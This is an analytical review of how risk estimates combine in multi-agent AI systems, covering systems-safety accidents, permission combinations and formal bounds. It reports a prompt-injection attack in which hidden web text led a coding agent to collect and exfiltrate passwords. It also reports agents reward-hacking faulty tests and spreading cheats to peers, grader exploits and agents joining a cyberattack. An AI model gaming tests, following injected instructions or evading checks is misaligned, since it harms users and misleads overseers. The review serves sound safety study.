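Wang would require each risk estimate to hold given everything known when the branch receives authority, including whatever the parent used to choose it, but doesn't show how to produce such an estimate. Wang's example is only arithmetic, and nobody has measured how strongly real agents select for risk. Selection may even bring the risk below r if the parent approves only thoroughly tested branches. A developer can check the effect of selection by comparing the monitor's predictions with outcomes in approved branches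 only, although this is slow when harms are rare.

### Harm without a failed component

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that components can cause an accident through the way they interact, even when each works as specified. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system and can't be determined by rating the parts. Most accident models instead assume that accidents come from component failures and that more reliable components prevent them. Leveson accepts this assumption for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past but rejects it for complex modern ones.

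Nobody knows for certain why NASA's Mars Polar Lander, launched in January 1999, was lost, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives the most likely sequence of events. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that produced a voltage on contact with the ground. The software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't describe it, so the software's designers didn't allow for it. The software apparently treated the false signal as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data, 40 meters above the surface, it stopped the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 meters per second.

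A table of component failures would have had no row for this accident, because the sensors behaved as expected and the software followed the requirements its designers had. The software was also supposed to protect against a premature touchdown signal, so one could say it failed, but a tester working from the requirements would have had no reason to simulate the signal from the unfolding legs.

For this accident, a complete list of harm modes would have included "engines stop above the ground", with the false signal as one of its causes. The engineers had all the facts needed to write that entry, but the document omitted it. However, the entry describes neither the sensor nor the software alone, so somebody had to look at both together to write it. A system of 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few teams will examine them all.

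*Beyond Normal Accidents* offers a more practical approach. It accepts that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that a thorough analysis of hazards can prevent whole classes of accident. For the lander, engineers could have started from the hazard and required a second kind of measurement to confirm the touchdown. That would have blocked a false signal from the legs whatever its cause. The extra check could also have delayed the shutdown beyond 50 milliseconds and tipped the lander over, so the engineers would have had to weigh one risk against the other.

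Leveson's evidence comes from five spacecraft accidents, picked because software was involved, so it can't show how often interactions cause harm compared with ordinary faults. One of the five looks much like an ordinary fault. In April 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a software file. A caller still needs the rows for component failures, but their total is incomplete.

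### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

Permissions can interact in the same way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the text telling it to collect the data and send it away. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

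Someone who reviewed the permissions two at a time could approve every pair and miss the risk of combining all three. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Types of Entanglement* describes failures of this kind, in which every pair of components passes its tests but the three fail together.

A caller can also acquire the missing permission by calling another component. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in tiny type on a web page led the main agent to collect passwords and code from the user's files. The agent then sent them out through a sub-agent that operated a web browser.

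Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this general kind, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the outward channel. The list is strong evidence that the combination is dangerous, but it doesn't include a rate, so it can't provide the probability for an expected-loss table.

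Several papers from 2026 prove that checking components one at a time can miss such combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the smallest possible case, in which one agent has ability A, another has ability B, and anyone with both can reach a forbidden result. The pair is unsafe even though each agent is safe alone. A diagram in which every arrow starts from a single ability can't represent this, because anything the pair could reach in it, one agent could already reach alone. A fault tree can represent it with an AND gate.

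Spera acknowledges that the idea is old. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed in 1987 that several standard security properties can hold for each part of a system but fail for the whole. One is noninterference, which roughly means that secret activity does not affect what ordinary users can observe.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct numbered sender and receiver agents. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives the number 1, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

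Therefore, no list of approved agents can separate the safe pairs exactly from the unsafe ones. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that approves both pairs must include all four agents. But that list also approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A list can still guarantee safety if it contains only senders, because no sender runs a program. However, it then rejects every safe pair of a sender and a receiver, including useful ones.

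A tester could expose receiver 1 by sending it many numbers. Franco and Gershenson therefore add a harder case, in which no agent runs the dangerous program. One agent scrambles the input, and another runs a program that unscrambles it and does the damage. Under their definition, this second program is not the dangerous program, because the two give different results on the same input. Most human reviewers would still call it dangerous, so this case is less worrying than it first appears. A monitor with access to both agents' work could work out what they do together. But the agents may belong to different organizations, and Reid and colleagues warn of failures between agents that no single organization's controls can cover.

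A caller can also forbid combinations of actions directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that this works under a strong condition. Each prohibited outcome must require at least one specific pair of actions, and the caller must ban at least one of those required pairs. Banning "read private data" together with "send outside the company" in one session would stop the theft that Willison describes, along with any legitimate task that needs both. The guarantee covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to prohibit, so an incomplete list is still a problem.

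Agents can also break a rule jointly because none of them knows it. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight leading language models in workflows where each agent knew only the policies of its own part of an organization. In risky cases, the agents broke a rule 13.8% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. Most violations occurred when data moved between parts of the organization, because the agent using the data didn't know the rules attached to it. The rates would presumably be lower in ordinary work.

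### Components that change one another

Other agents' behavior can also change an agent's failure rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

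In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label for whether the automatic tests had accepted it. The rates below come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (agent alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
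| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

A developer who tested agents alone and found that 7% cheated would expect about one cheater in a team of 16. After one cheat was accepted, the rate was 94%, which would mean about 15 cheaters. Catching the cheat didn't undo the effect. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

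The size of the increase depends on the starting point. A sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. In a more controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for the table. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

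Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, nobody copied the planted cheat. The difference between 44% and 2% may therefore partly reflect how tempting it was to cheat on each problem. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copy one another.

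The effect faded when the conversation ended. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be an easy way to limit the spread of cheating.

These experiments covered a single kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. One model supplied about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The developer of a calling system can't assume a general rate of copying and needs to test the system's own agents with access to one another's graded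 work.

Google DeepMind observed a similar spread without planting anything. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that it gave 100 agents 71 formal mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had false solutions accepted for the other 34. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm. Although only 14% of the agents cheated, 48% of the accepted results were false.

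Franco and Gershenson describe a more serious incident, in which one agent opened an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and most of those active on it joined a cyberattack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused misbehavior, which would be another case of selection. Redwood Research hypothesizes that training models to work as sub-agents could make them more likely to copy their peers.

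### Accidents and defection

In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, Gooen divides harm modes into two kinds. An accident happens when a component tries to do its task and fails, as when a model invents a citation. Defection happens when a component in effect pursues something other than the user's interests, whether or not it deceives anyone. Gooen splits the research assistant's expected loss accordingly:

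| Component | Accident | Defection | Defection's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | $130 | $20 | 13% |
| Code Deployer | $1,030 | $70 | 6% |
| Coordinator | $116 | $404 | 78% |
| **Whole system** | **$1,276** | **$494** | **28%** |

The Coordinator's large share comes mostly from the assumption that four out of five grants of excessive permissions would be strategic. Gooen gives no data for this assumption and marks similar estimates for general types of component as highly uncertain. Gooen also expects more capable systems to have fewer accidents and possibly more defection, which is plausible but not a measured trend.

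The distinction between accidents and defection matters because the same check can miss them at different rates. Suppose a test suite covers 90% of a program and catches 99% of the bugs there, but only 40% of the bugs in the rest. If bugs are spread evenly, the suite misses 6.9% of them. A component trying to insert harmful code, with information about what the tests cover, would put it in the uncovered part, where the suite misses 60%. The right escape probability for accidents is the average miss rate, weighted by how often each kind of error occurs, but for defection it can be as high as the worst miss rate.

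Adding checks helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Even if two independent checks together miss only 1% of errors, a component that can find one of those errors can send it every time. More checks make such errors rarer and harder to find, but this helps much less against a component that can study the checks than against one that has to guess.

Testing has the same weakness. Even 46,000 deployments without a failure are good evidence only if the component behaves in real use as it did in the test. Gooen notes that accidents leave traces in logs and tests, while defection may be actively hidden.

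Vaid's experiments support part of this argument. The automatic tests accepted the cheats because the agents had written their code to pass them, while a reviewer that read the code rejected nearly all the cheats. Using a different kind of check helped far more than improving the tests' average accuracy would have. Because Vaid had shown the agents the faulty test, the experiments don't measure how often agents look for weak spots. DeepMind's agent did find the flaw in the grader by itself, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

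A caller that doesn't know how often the verifier catches deliberate breaches can still calculate both extremes. Gooen attributes half of the Code Deployer's $100 breach risk to error and half to intent. If the verifier catches 99% of both, $1 of risk remains, and the research assistant's total is $1,671 a month. If it catches 99% of the errors but misses every deliberate breach, $50.50 remains, and the total is about $1,720, still within the $2,000 budget. If all breaches were deliberate and the verifier missed them all, the total would be $1,770, the same as with no verifier.

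## What has been proved about inherited risk

A guarantee on a caller's risk requires a proof that the risk can't exceed a stated figure as long as certain conditions hold. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved several such results. Most rely on the union bound, by which the chance of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their chances. The results differ mainly in what information they require about each component before the figures can be added.

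### Adding errors step by step

*A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) builds the union bound into Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct. A statement in Hoare logic means that if a program starts in a state satisfying one condition, it will end in a state satisfying another. The paper extends this to programs that make random choices by adding a number β to each statement, so that the program fails to satisfy the second condition with probability at most β.

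Suppose one program takes any state satisfying condition P to a state satisfying Q, except with probability β₁, and another takes any state satisfying Q to one satisfying R, except with probability β₂. By the sequencing rule, running them in order takes any state satisfying P to one satisfying R, except with probability at most β₁ + β₂.

The combined run fails only if the first program fails to reach Q, or if it reaches Q and the second program then fails to reach R. The first event has probability at most β₁. The other has probability at most β₂, because the second program's guarantee covers every state that satisfies Q, including whichever one the first program produces. The rule therefore holds without assuming that the two programs' failures are independent.

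A guarantee about every state is much stronger than an average failure rate. Suppose the Summarizer in Gooen's research assistant misreports 2% of papers overall but half of those in one small field. Its β for "any paper" is then 0.5. A smaller β requires a condition that excludes that field, and the Coordinator has to meet that condition whenever it sends a paper.

The logic also has rules for other ways of combining programs. A program that chooses between two branches gets the larger of their two errors, since only one branch runs. A loop adds up the errors from all its rounds. For a call to an outside component whose code nobody can inspect, the logic assumes only the type of the answer, such as "a number", so any guarantee has to hold whatever the component returns.

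One of the worked programs uses private data to pick the best of several options. To protect the people in the data, it adds random noise to each option's score and returns the option with the highest noisy score. A smaller value of the setting ε means more noise. With n options, each score's noise has a probability of at most β/n of exceeding a margin of (2/ε) × ln(n/β). Adding these probabilities over all n options gives at most a β chance that any score's noise exceeds the margin. If none does, the winner's true score is less than two margins below the best one. With ε = 1 and β = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the shortfall is no more than about 30 points for 100 options, or 40 for 1,000. Having ten times as many options adds only about ten points because the bound grows with the logarithm of n.

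*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) extends the method to a language in which programs can take other programs as inputs. In both logics, someone still has to supply the error of each basic random step. A known formula gives this error for the noise, but for a language model it would have to come from tests.

### Error credits

Adding up the error bounds of all steps overstates the total risk when some steps run only occasionally. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) reduces this overestimate by treating the allowed error as a resource that a proof uses up. A successful proof that starts with a credit of 0.07 shows that the program violates its specification with probability at most 0.07. The proof can split the credit between two components, say into 0.02 and 0.05, but can't copy it. At a random choice, it can also give different amounts to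 different outcomes, as long as the average doesn't exceed the credit it had. An outcome that receives a full credit of 1 needs no further proof, because a probability of failure can't exceed 1.

Suppose the Code Deployer keeps trying until the tests accept its work:

```
repeat
    write a draft
until the tests accept the draft
release the draft
```

In this invented example, each attempt produces a good draft that the tests accept 79% of the time, a draft that the tests reject 20% of the time, and a buggy draft that the tests accept 1% of the time. Let x be the starting credit. The proof gives 0 to the good outcome, 1 to the accepted bug and x to the rejection, so that the loop can begin again with the credit it had at the start. The average must equal x:

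0.79 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × x = x

This gives x = 0.0125, so the program releases a bug at most 1.25% of the time, however many attempts it makes. With a cap of ten attempts, Barthe and colleagues' loop rule would add 1% for each attempt, giving a bound of 10%.

The proof assumes that the three probabilities are the same on every attempt, whatever happened before. But a rejection may be a sign that the task is hard, in which case the probabilities could differ on later attempts. If the chance of an accepted bug rose to 5% on every attempt after the first, the total chance would be 2.25%.

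### Guarantees that depend on other components

A component's promise often depends on what the components around it do, and they may do it only most of the time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, prove a rule for this case. It has two premises:

- Component 1 satisfies property A with probability at least a, whatever surrounds it.
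- Component 2 satisfies property G with probability at least g in any surroundings where A holds with probability at least a.

The two components running together then satisfy G with probability at least g.

Suppose the Coordinator labels hostile text as untrusted at least 99% of the time. Suppose also that the Code Deployer never acts on labeled text, and acts on unlabeled hostile text at most 5% of the time, whatever the text contains. In any surroundings where at least 99% of hostile text is labeled, the Code Deployer acts on hostile text with probability at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%. By the rule, this limit also holds for the two components together. The two rates can be multiplied because the 5% limit applies to every unlabeled text, including the cleverly written ones that the Coordinator is most likely to miss.

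The proof treats each component as part of the other's surroundings. Anything the pair does, component 1 could do in some surroundings with the same probabilities, so A holds with probability at least a. Component 2 is then in surroundings that its own guarantee covers. The proof requires each property to be that something bad never happens, and each component to be a finite model with known probabilities. Software can check such models automatically, but nobody has one of a large language model.

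Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar chain of guarantees for their three layers of checks on language-model agents, with measured rates in place of a model. Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. If "safe" means that all three guarantees hold, the probability that the agent is safe is the product of the layers' rates, each measured in cases where the earlier guarantees held. With their illustrative rates of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the agent is safe 85.7% of the time. The rates are hard to measure because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so the standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly. The rates also need measuring again whenever the model changes.

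Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula for callers who know only how often each pair of layers fails together, and this formula is wrong. It starts from the floor based on the separate rates and adds all three pairwise rates. With separate rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and each pair failing together 2% of the time, it gives

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.83

The figure they call a lower bound can exceed the true value, because every pairwise rate includes the cases where all three layers fail. The probability of a triple failure therefore has to be subtracted from the sum. The exact figure in their own table is 0.826, which is below their bound. Adding any two of the pairwise rates instead of all three gives a valid lower bound. Here that is 0.81, and the exact figure could be that low with these rates.

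The two exact figures in the table, 0.857 and 0.826, should also agree, since they describe the same probability. They differ because the inputs conflict. A conditional rate of 0.94 for the second layer implies that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%. The framework is sound, but its users should take all the rates from one set of runs.

### A risk budget for agents that create agents

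An agent that creates other agents decides its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance. Wang proves a bound for this case. The system's designer defines a harm and sets a budget δ, the largest acceptable probability that the harm occurs during the whole run. A governor, which is a program separate from the agents, decides when a branch gets authority to do something irreversible. Wang calls each such grant an activation. Before activation i, the governor assigns it an allowance aᵢ. The theorem has two conditions:

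- Given everything known before the activation, including whatever led the parent to choose this branch, the chance that the activation causes the harm is at most aᵢ.
- The allowances add up to at most δ in every possible run.

The probability that any activation causes the harm is then at most δ. The proof has three steps:

1. By the union bound, the chance of harm from any of the first n activations is at most the sum of the chances for each one.
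2. The chance that activation i causes harm is an average, over all possible histories, of its chance given the history. For every history that chance is at most aᵢ, so the sum in step 1 is at most the average total of the allowances.
3. The total never exceeds δ in any run, so its average can't exceed δ. This holds for every n, and therefore also for a run with no end.

Suppose the budget is 5% and the first activation gets 1%. If it goes well, which happens half the time, the governor gives the next branch 2%. Otherwise the task looks harder and the next branch gets 4%. No run uses more than 5%, and the chance of harm is at most 1% plus an average of 3%, or 4%. The proof still works even though the governor changed its plan in response to what happened, because each allowance was correct when the governor approved it. It also works if the agents share a model and fail together.

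This holds only if Wang's governor is strict. It deducts the allowance in the same operation that approves the request, so two requests can't use the same allowance. A retry after the branch has used its authority counts as a new activation. A permission that lasts an hour needs an allowance that covers everything the branch could do in that hour. A request approved by a person goes through the governor again, so the deduction still applies.

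The evidence needed for a valid allowance grows with the number of activations. A system that makes 1,000 activations on a 5% risk budget can give each one 0.005% on average. To show with 99% confidence that one fixed kind of activation is that safe, a tester would need about 92,000 trials without harm. The trials would also have to resemble the branches that the parent picks in use. The bound also fails if the sandbox leaks or someone compromises the governor.

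### Splitting a budget without copying it

The governor doesn't have to keep the whole budget in one place. Wang lets each agent hold a balance and pass some of it to the agents it authorizes, under one rule:

what the agent spends itself + the balances it gives its children ≤ the balance it received

Suppose the root holds 5%, uses 1% on its own activations, and gives 2% to each of two children. One child uses 0.5% and gives 1.5% to a grandchild. However far this continues, the amounts used and the balances still held add up to at most 5%, because every hand-off divides an existing balance. If the root instead told each child that the limit was 5%, the total could reach 11%, with 1% from the root and 5% from each child. Agents in a sandbox get computing time but no risk balance, since they can't cause the harm.

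Gooen's $5 million example in the Delegation Risk Framework follows the same arithmetic. The board keeps $500,000, the chief executive $1.5 million, the executives $2 million, the managers $400,000 and the employees $600,000, which add up to $5 million. Adding up what each level receives would give $14.1 million, because money that passes through several levels would be counted at each one.

But no theorem supports the example, because its limits don't cap the losses that people actually cause. Adding Wang's first condition, stated in dollars, would connect the limits to those losses. If the expected loss of every decision, given everything known beforehand, is at most the sum charged for it, and the charges never total more than $5 million, then the company's expected loss is at most $5 million. The proof is the same, except that it doesn't need the union bound, because expected losses add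 exactly.

The example also misstates the effect of tightening the limits. The page lists a 67% "risk reduction" when the company cuts each employee's budget from $3,000 to $1,000. But the board's total is still $5 million, and the board and the chief executive now keep more of it for their own decisions. The risk falls only if they make better decisions than the people below them did, or leave part of their budgets unspent.

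### Certificates from joint measurements

When a system calls a fixed set of components, measuring how often they succeed together can give a tighter guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues use such measurements to derive a lower bound on the reliability of a chain in which every component must work.

With four components, each task produces one of 16 patterns of success and failure, whose probabilities are unknown. Tests estimate how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and perhaps how often each group of three does, with a confidence interval for each rate. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the lowest possible chance that all four components work, given those intervals.

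The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that this figure is at or below the true reliability. By the union bound, all the intervals contain their true values at once with at least 95% probability. When they do, the true pattern of failures is one of the candidates in the search, so the lowest reliability among the candidates can't be above the true reliability. The proof assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the mix of tasks the system will meet, but it needs no assumption about how the components fail together.

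In one test with 717 tasks, measuring single components and pairs gave a floor of 0.2455. Adding measurements of the four groups of three raised it to 0.4116. The system hadn't changed, but the extra data ruled out the worst patterns. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that no higher floor can be derived from the same measured rates.

Each extra measurement widens every interval, because the 5% chance of error has to cover more of them. The number of patterns doubles with each component, so eight components have 256 and 30 have over a billion. If the developers can run the whole chain on the same tasks, they can count how often it succeeds, so the linear program is for chains that nobody has yet run from end to end.

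An engineer might fit a standard model of dependence instead of searching every possible pattern, and report a confidence bound from that model. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this bound can be badly wrong. In their example of three components, the fitted model estimates that all three work on 39.2% of tasks, but the true figure could be as low as 33.0%. One component works on 60% of tasks, and each of the other two works alongside it on 46.5%, so all three must work together on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0%.

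The measured rates are the same in both cases, so more data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. More data does shrink the safety margin. If the margin were 0.8/√n for n tasks, the typical lower bound would develop as follows:

| Tasks | Typical lower bound from the fitted model | True reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.2% | 33.0% |
| 400 | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 38.4% | 33.0% |

With 100 tasks the bound is usually safe, and with 10,000 it is almost always too high. The theorem applies whenever the fitted model overstates the true reliability. If the model is right, the bound works as intended, but the engineer can't tell from single and pairwise rates whether the model is right or overstates reliability.

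A confidence bound can also mislead a team that checks the results every day and stops when they look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a betting test. To test whether a system's success rate is above 80%, the team starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by 1.2 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure. If the success rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. By a theorem Ville proved in 1939, the probability that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20. The team can look as often as it likes and issue a certificate once the money reaches $20, for example after 17 successes in a row.

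The certificate rejects only the hypothesis that the success rate was at or below 80% all along, so it stays valid if the system later gets worse. In one test, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a certified process through 340 consecutive failures and it remained certified, which is how the theorem is meant to work. A caller therefore needs a separate alarm to detect decline.

### Bounding the worst step along a path

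Shabadi and Alur use the union bound to limit the worst loss on a drone's flight, splitting the allowed chance of exceeding that limit among the agents. Their algorithm also chooses the route by going through the map room by room. For each room and each amount of the allowed chance used so far, it keeps only the best route found. It therefore doesn't have to check every route, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map.

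Their first theorem is that the reported loss is a valid upper limit for the chosen route, up to a sampling error. This holds without assuming independence. The sampling error is 0.11 for a map with four rooms, 100 possible budget levels, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence. So when the algorithm aims for a loss that 90% of flights stay below, the theorem guarantees only about 79%. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 1.3 million samples. The algorithm did much better in their tests, where about 91% of flights stayed below the reported loss.

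The other theorem limits how much too high the reported loss can be, and it does assume that the agents' losses are independent. With unlimited samples and budget levels, a 10% target then gives a reported loss no higher than the level that 90.5% of flights on the best route stay below. The union bound overestimates the risk only slightly here because independent agents rarely have a bad step on the same flight. If the losses are perfectly correlated, the reported loss is still safe but can be far too high. In simulations, it remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5.

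Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is plausible because the losses measure an agent's behavior rather than its success. Independence seems doubtful in their other example, where one agent retrieves data and the next writes a program to plot it, because both may invent facts about the same obscure country.

### Security properties that composition can destroy

All these results concern bad events that either happen or don't in a single run, such as a crash or a forbidden deployment, whereas secrecy can't be judged from a single run.

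A small example in the spirit of McCullough's 1987 result shows how two components that each protect a secret on their own can leak one when combined. Component A holds a secret bit s. It sends B a random bit m over a private line, and B sends back a random bit k at the same moment. A then publishes whether s + m + k is odd or even, and B publishes whether m + k is odd or even. A's announcement alone reveals nothing about s, because m is random and hidden. B's announcement alone reveals nothing about m, because k is random and hidden. But an outsider who sees both announcements learns s, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

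McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, explains why ordinary methods of composition don't cover such cases. Whether a system keeps a secret depends on what an observer would have seen in other runs with other secrets. Secrecy is therefore a property of the whole set of possible runs and can't be checked by inspecting any single run. McLean works out which ways of connecting components preserve which properties of this type. A few secrecy properties survive composition, but a caller can't assume that two components that each keep secrets will do so together.

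A caller can still list a leak as a harm mode in an expected-loss table. The leak's probability has to come from a study of the connected system, because in this example each component would have a leak probability of zero on its own, but the pair leaks every time.

### Two theorems that establish less than they seem to

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, state a "composition theorem" for paths along which a failure spreads, for example from a robot's sensors to its motors. Their risk score for a path multiplies five factors and divides by a sixth:

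risk = frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification / control effectiveness

Control effectiveness is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. The theorem states that if the path is valid, all five factors have values, and control effectiveness is well defined, then the score is also well defined and the formula keeps the same form in every field. The proof substitutes the values into the formula.

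The theorem therefore doesn't establish how the risks of two components combine, or whether the score predicts losses. The score can also be undefined. If the controls prevent every catastrophe, calculating control effectiveness requires dividing by zero. If no catastrophe was possible without the controls, control effectiveness is zero, and calculating the risk score requires dividing by it. In a warehouse robot example, the controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, and the reported risk is 2,563,283, with no unit. Karim and colleagues say that such scores are for comparison only.

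*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) gives a bound on accountability in a chain of agents. Each agent receives a "delegation degree" between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority that the agent above it hands over. An agent's share of responsibility is the product of all the degrees down to its own, times the fraction it doesn't pass on. The last agent keeps everything that reaches it. Under Sun's bound, no agent's share in a chain of k agents exceeds 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ, where d is the largest degree in the chain.

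Sun's bound is true but nearly useless, because a simple argument gives a tighter one. An agent can't be responsible for more than it received, so no share exceeds d. With d = 0.8 and five agents, this limits each share to 0.8, while Sun's formula gives a limit of 0.9997. Sun's limit also rises as the chain gets longer, although the largest possible share doesn't.

The supporting proofs contain errors. Sun claims that the shares add up to 1, but they add up to the first delegation degree, because the formula leaves out the share of the principal who started the chain. The proof of the bound also reverses an inequality, and the bound still holds only because it is so loose. With degrees of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the first agent's share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but the proof implies it is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

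Even a corrected version would describe only who is responsible for a failure, and a chain with perfectly divided responsibility can still cause any amount of harm. Sun's "safety monotonicity" theorem is closer to a claim about risk. Under this theorem, giving safety more weight in training makes the resulting policy at least as safe. But Sun assumes that more weight on safety never increases the average rate of unsafe decisions, which is almost the conclusion. Sun also claims that the conclusion holds in each situation separately, which doesn't follow from an average. The paper includes a plan for experiments but no results.

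### Assumptions and conclusions

| Result | What must hold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing rule (Barthe and colleagues) | Each step's error limit holds from every state that meets its starting condition | The caller's error is at most the sum of the steps' errors |
| Error credits (Aguirre and colleagues) | The probabilities of each random choice are known | The error is at most the starting credit, which can be an average over branches |
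| Assume-guarantee rule (Kwiatkowska and colleagues) | Finite models of both components; the first meets the assumption of the second often enough | The pair meets the guarantee of the second component |
| Chain of layers (Bensalem and colleagues) | Each rate comes from cases in which the earlier layers held | The exact probability that all layers hold |
| Total-harm theorem (Wang) | Each allowance is valid given everything known beforehand; allowances never exceed the budget | The chance of any harm is at most the budget |
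| Linear-program floor (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Test tasks are independent draws from the mix met in use | With the chosen confidence, the chain is at least as reliable as the floor |
| Fitted-model theorem (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | The model overstates the true reliability | With enough data, the confidence bound is almost always too high |
| Betting test (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | The team fixes each bet before seeing the next result | At most a 5% chance of ever certifying a system that never exceeds the target rate |
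| Limit on the worst step (Shabadi and Alur) | Enough samples of each agent's losses; independence only for tightness | Losses exceed the reported figure no more often than allowed, up to sampling error |
| Secrecy under composition (McCullough, McLean) | Each component keeps its secrets when alone | Nothing, in general, about the connected system |
| Composition theorem (Karim and colleagues) | Every factor has a value and control effectiveness is above zero | The risk score exists |
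| Accountability bound (Sun) | No delegation degree exceeds d | No agent's share of responsibility exceeds d; nothing about harm |
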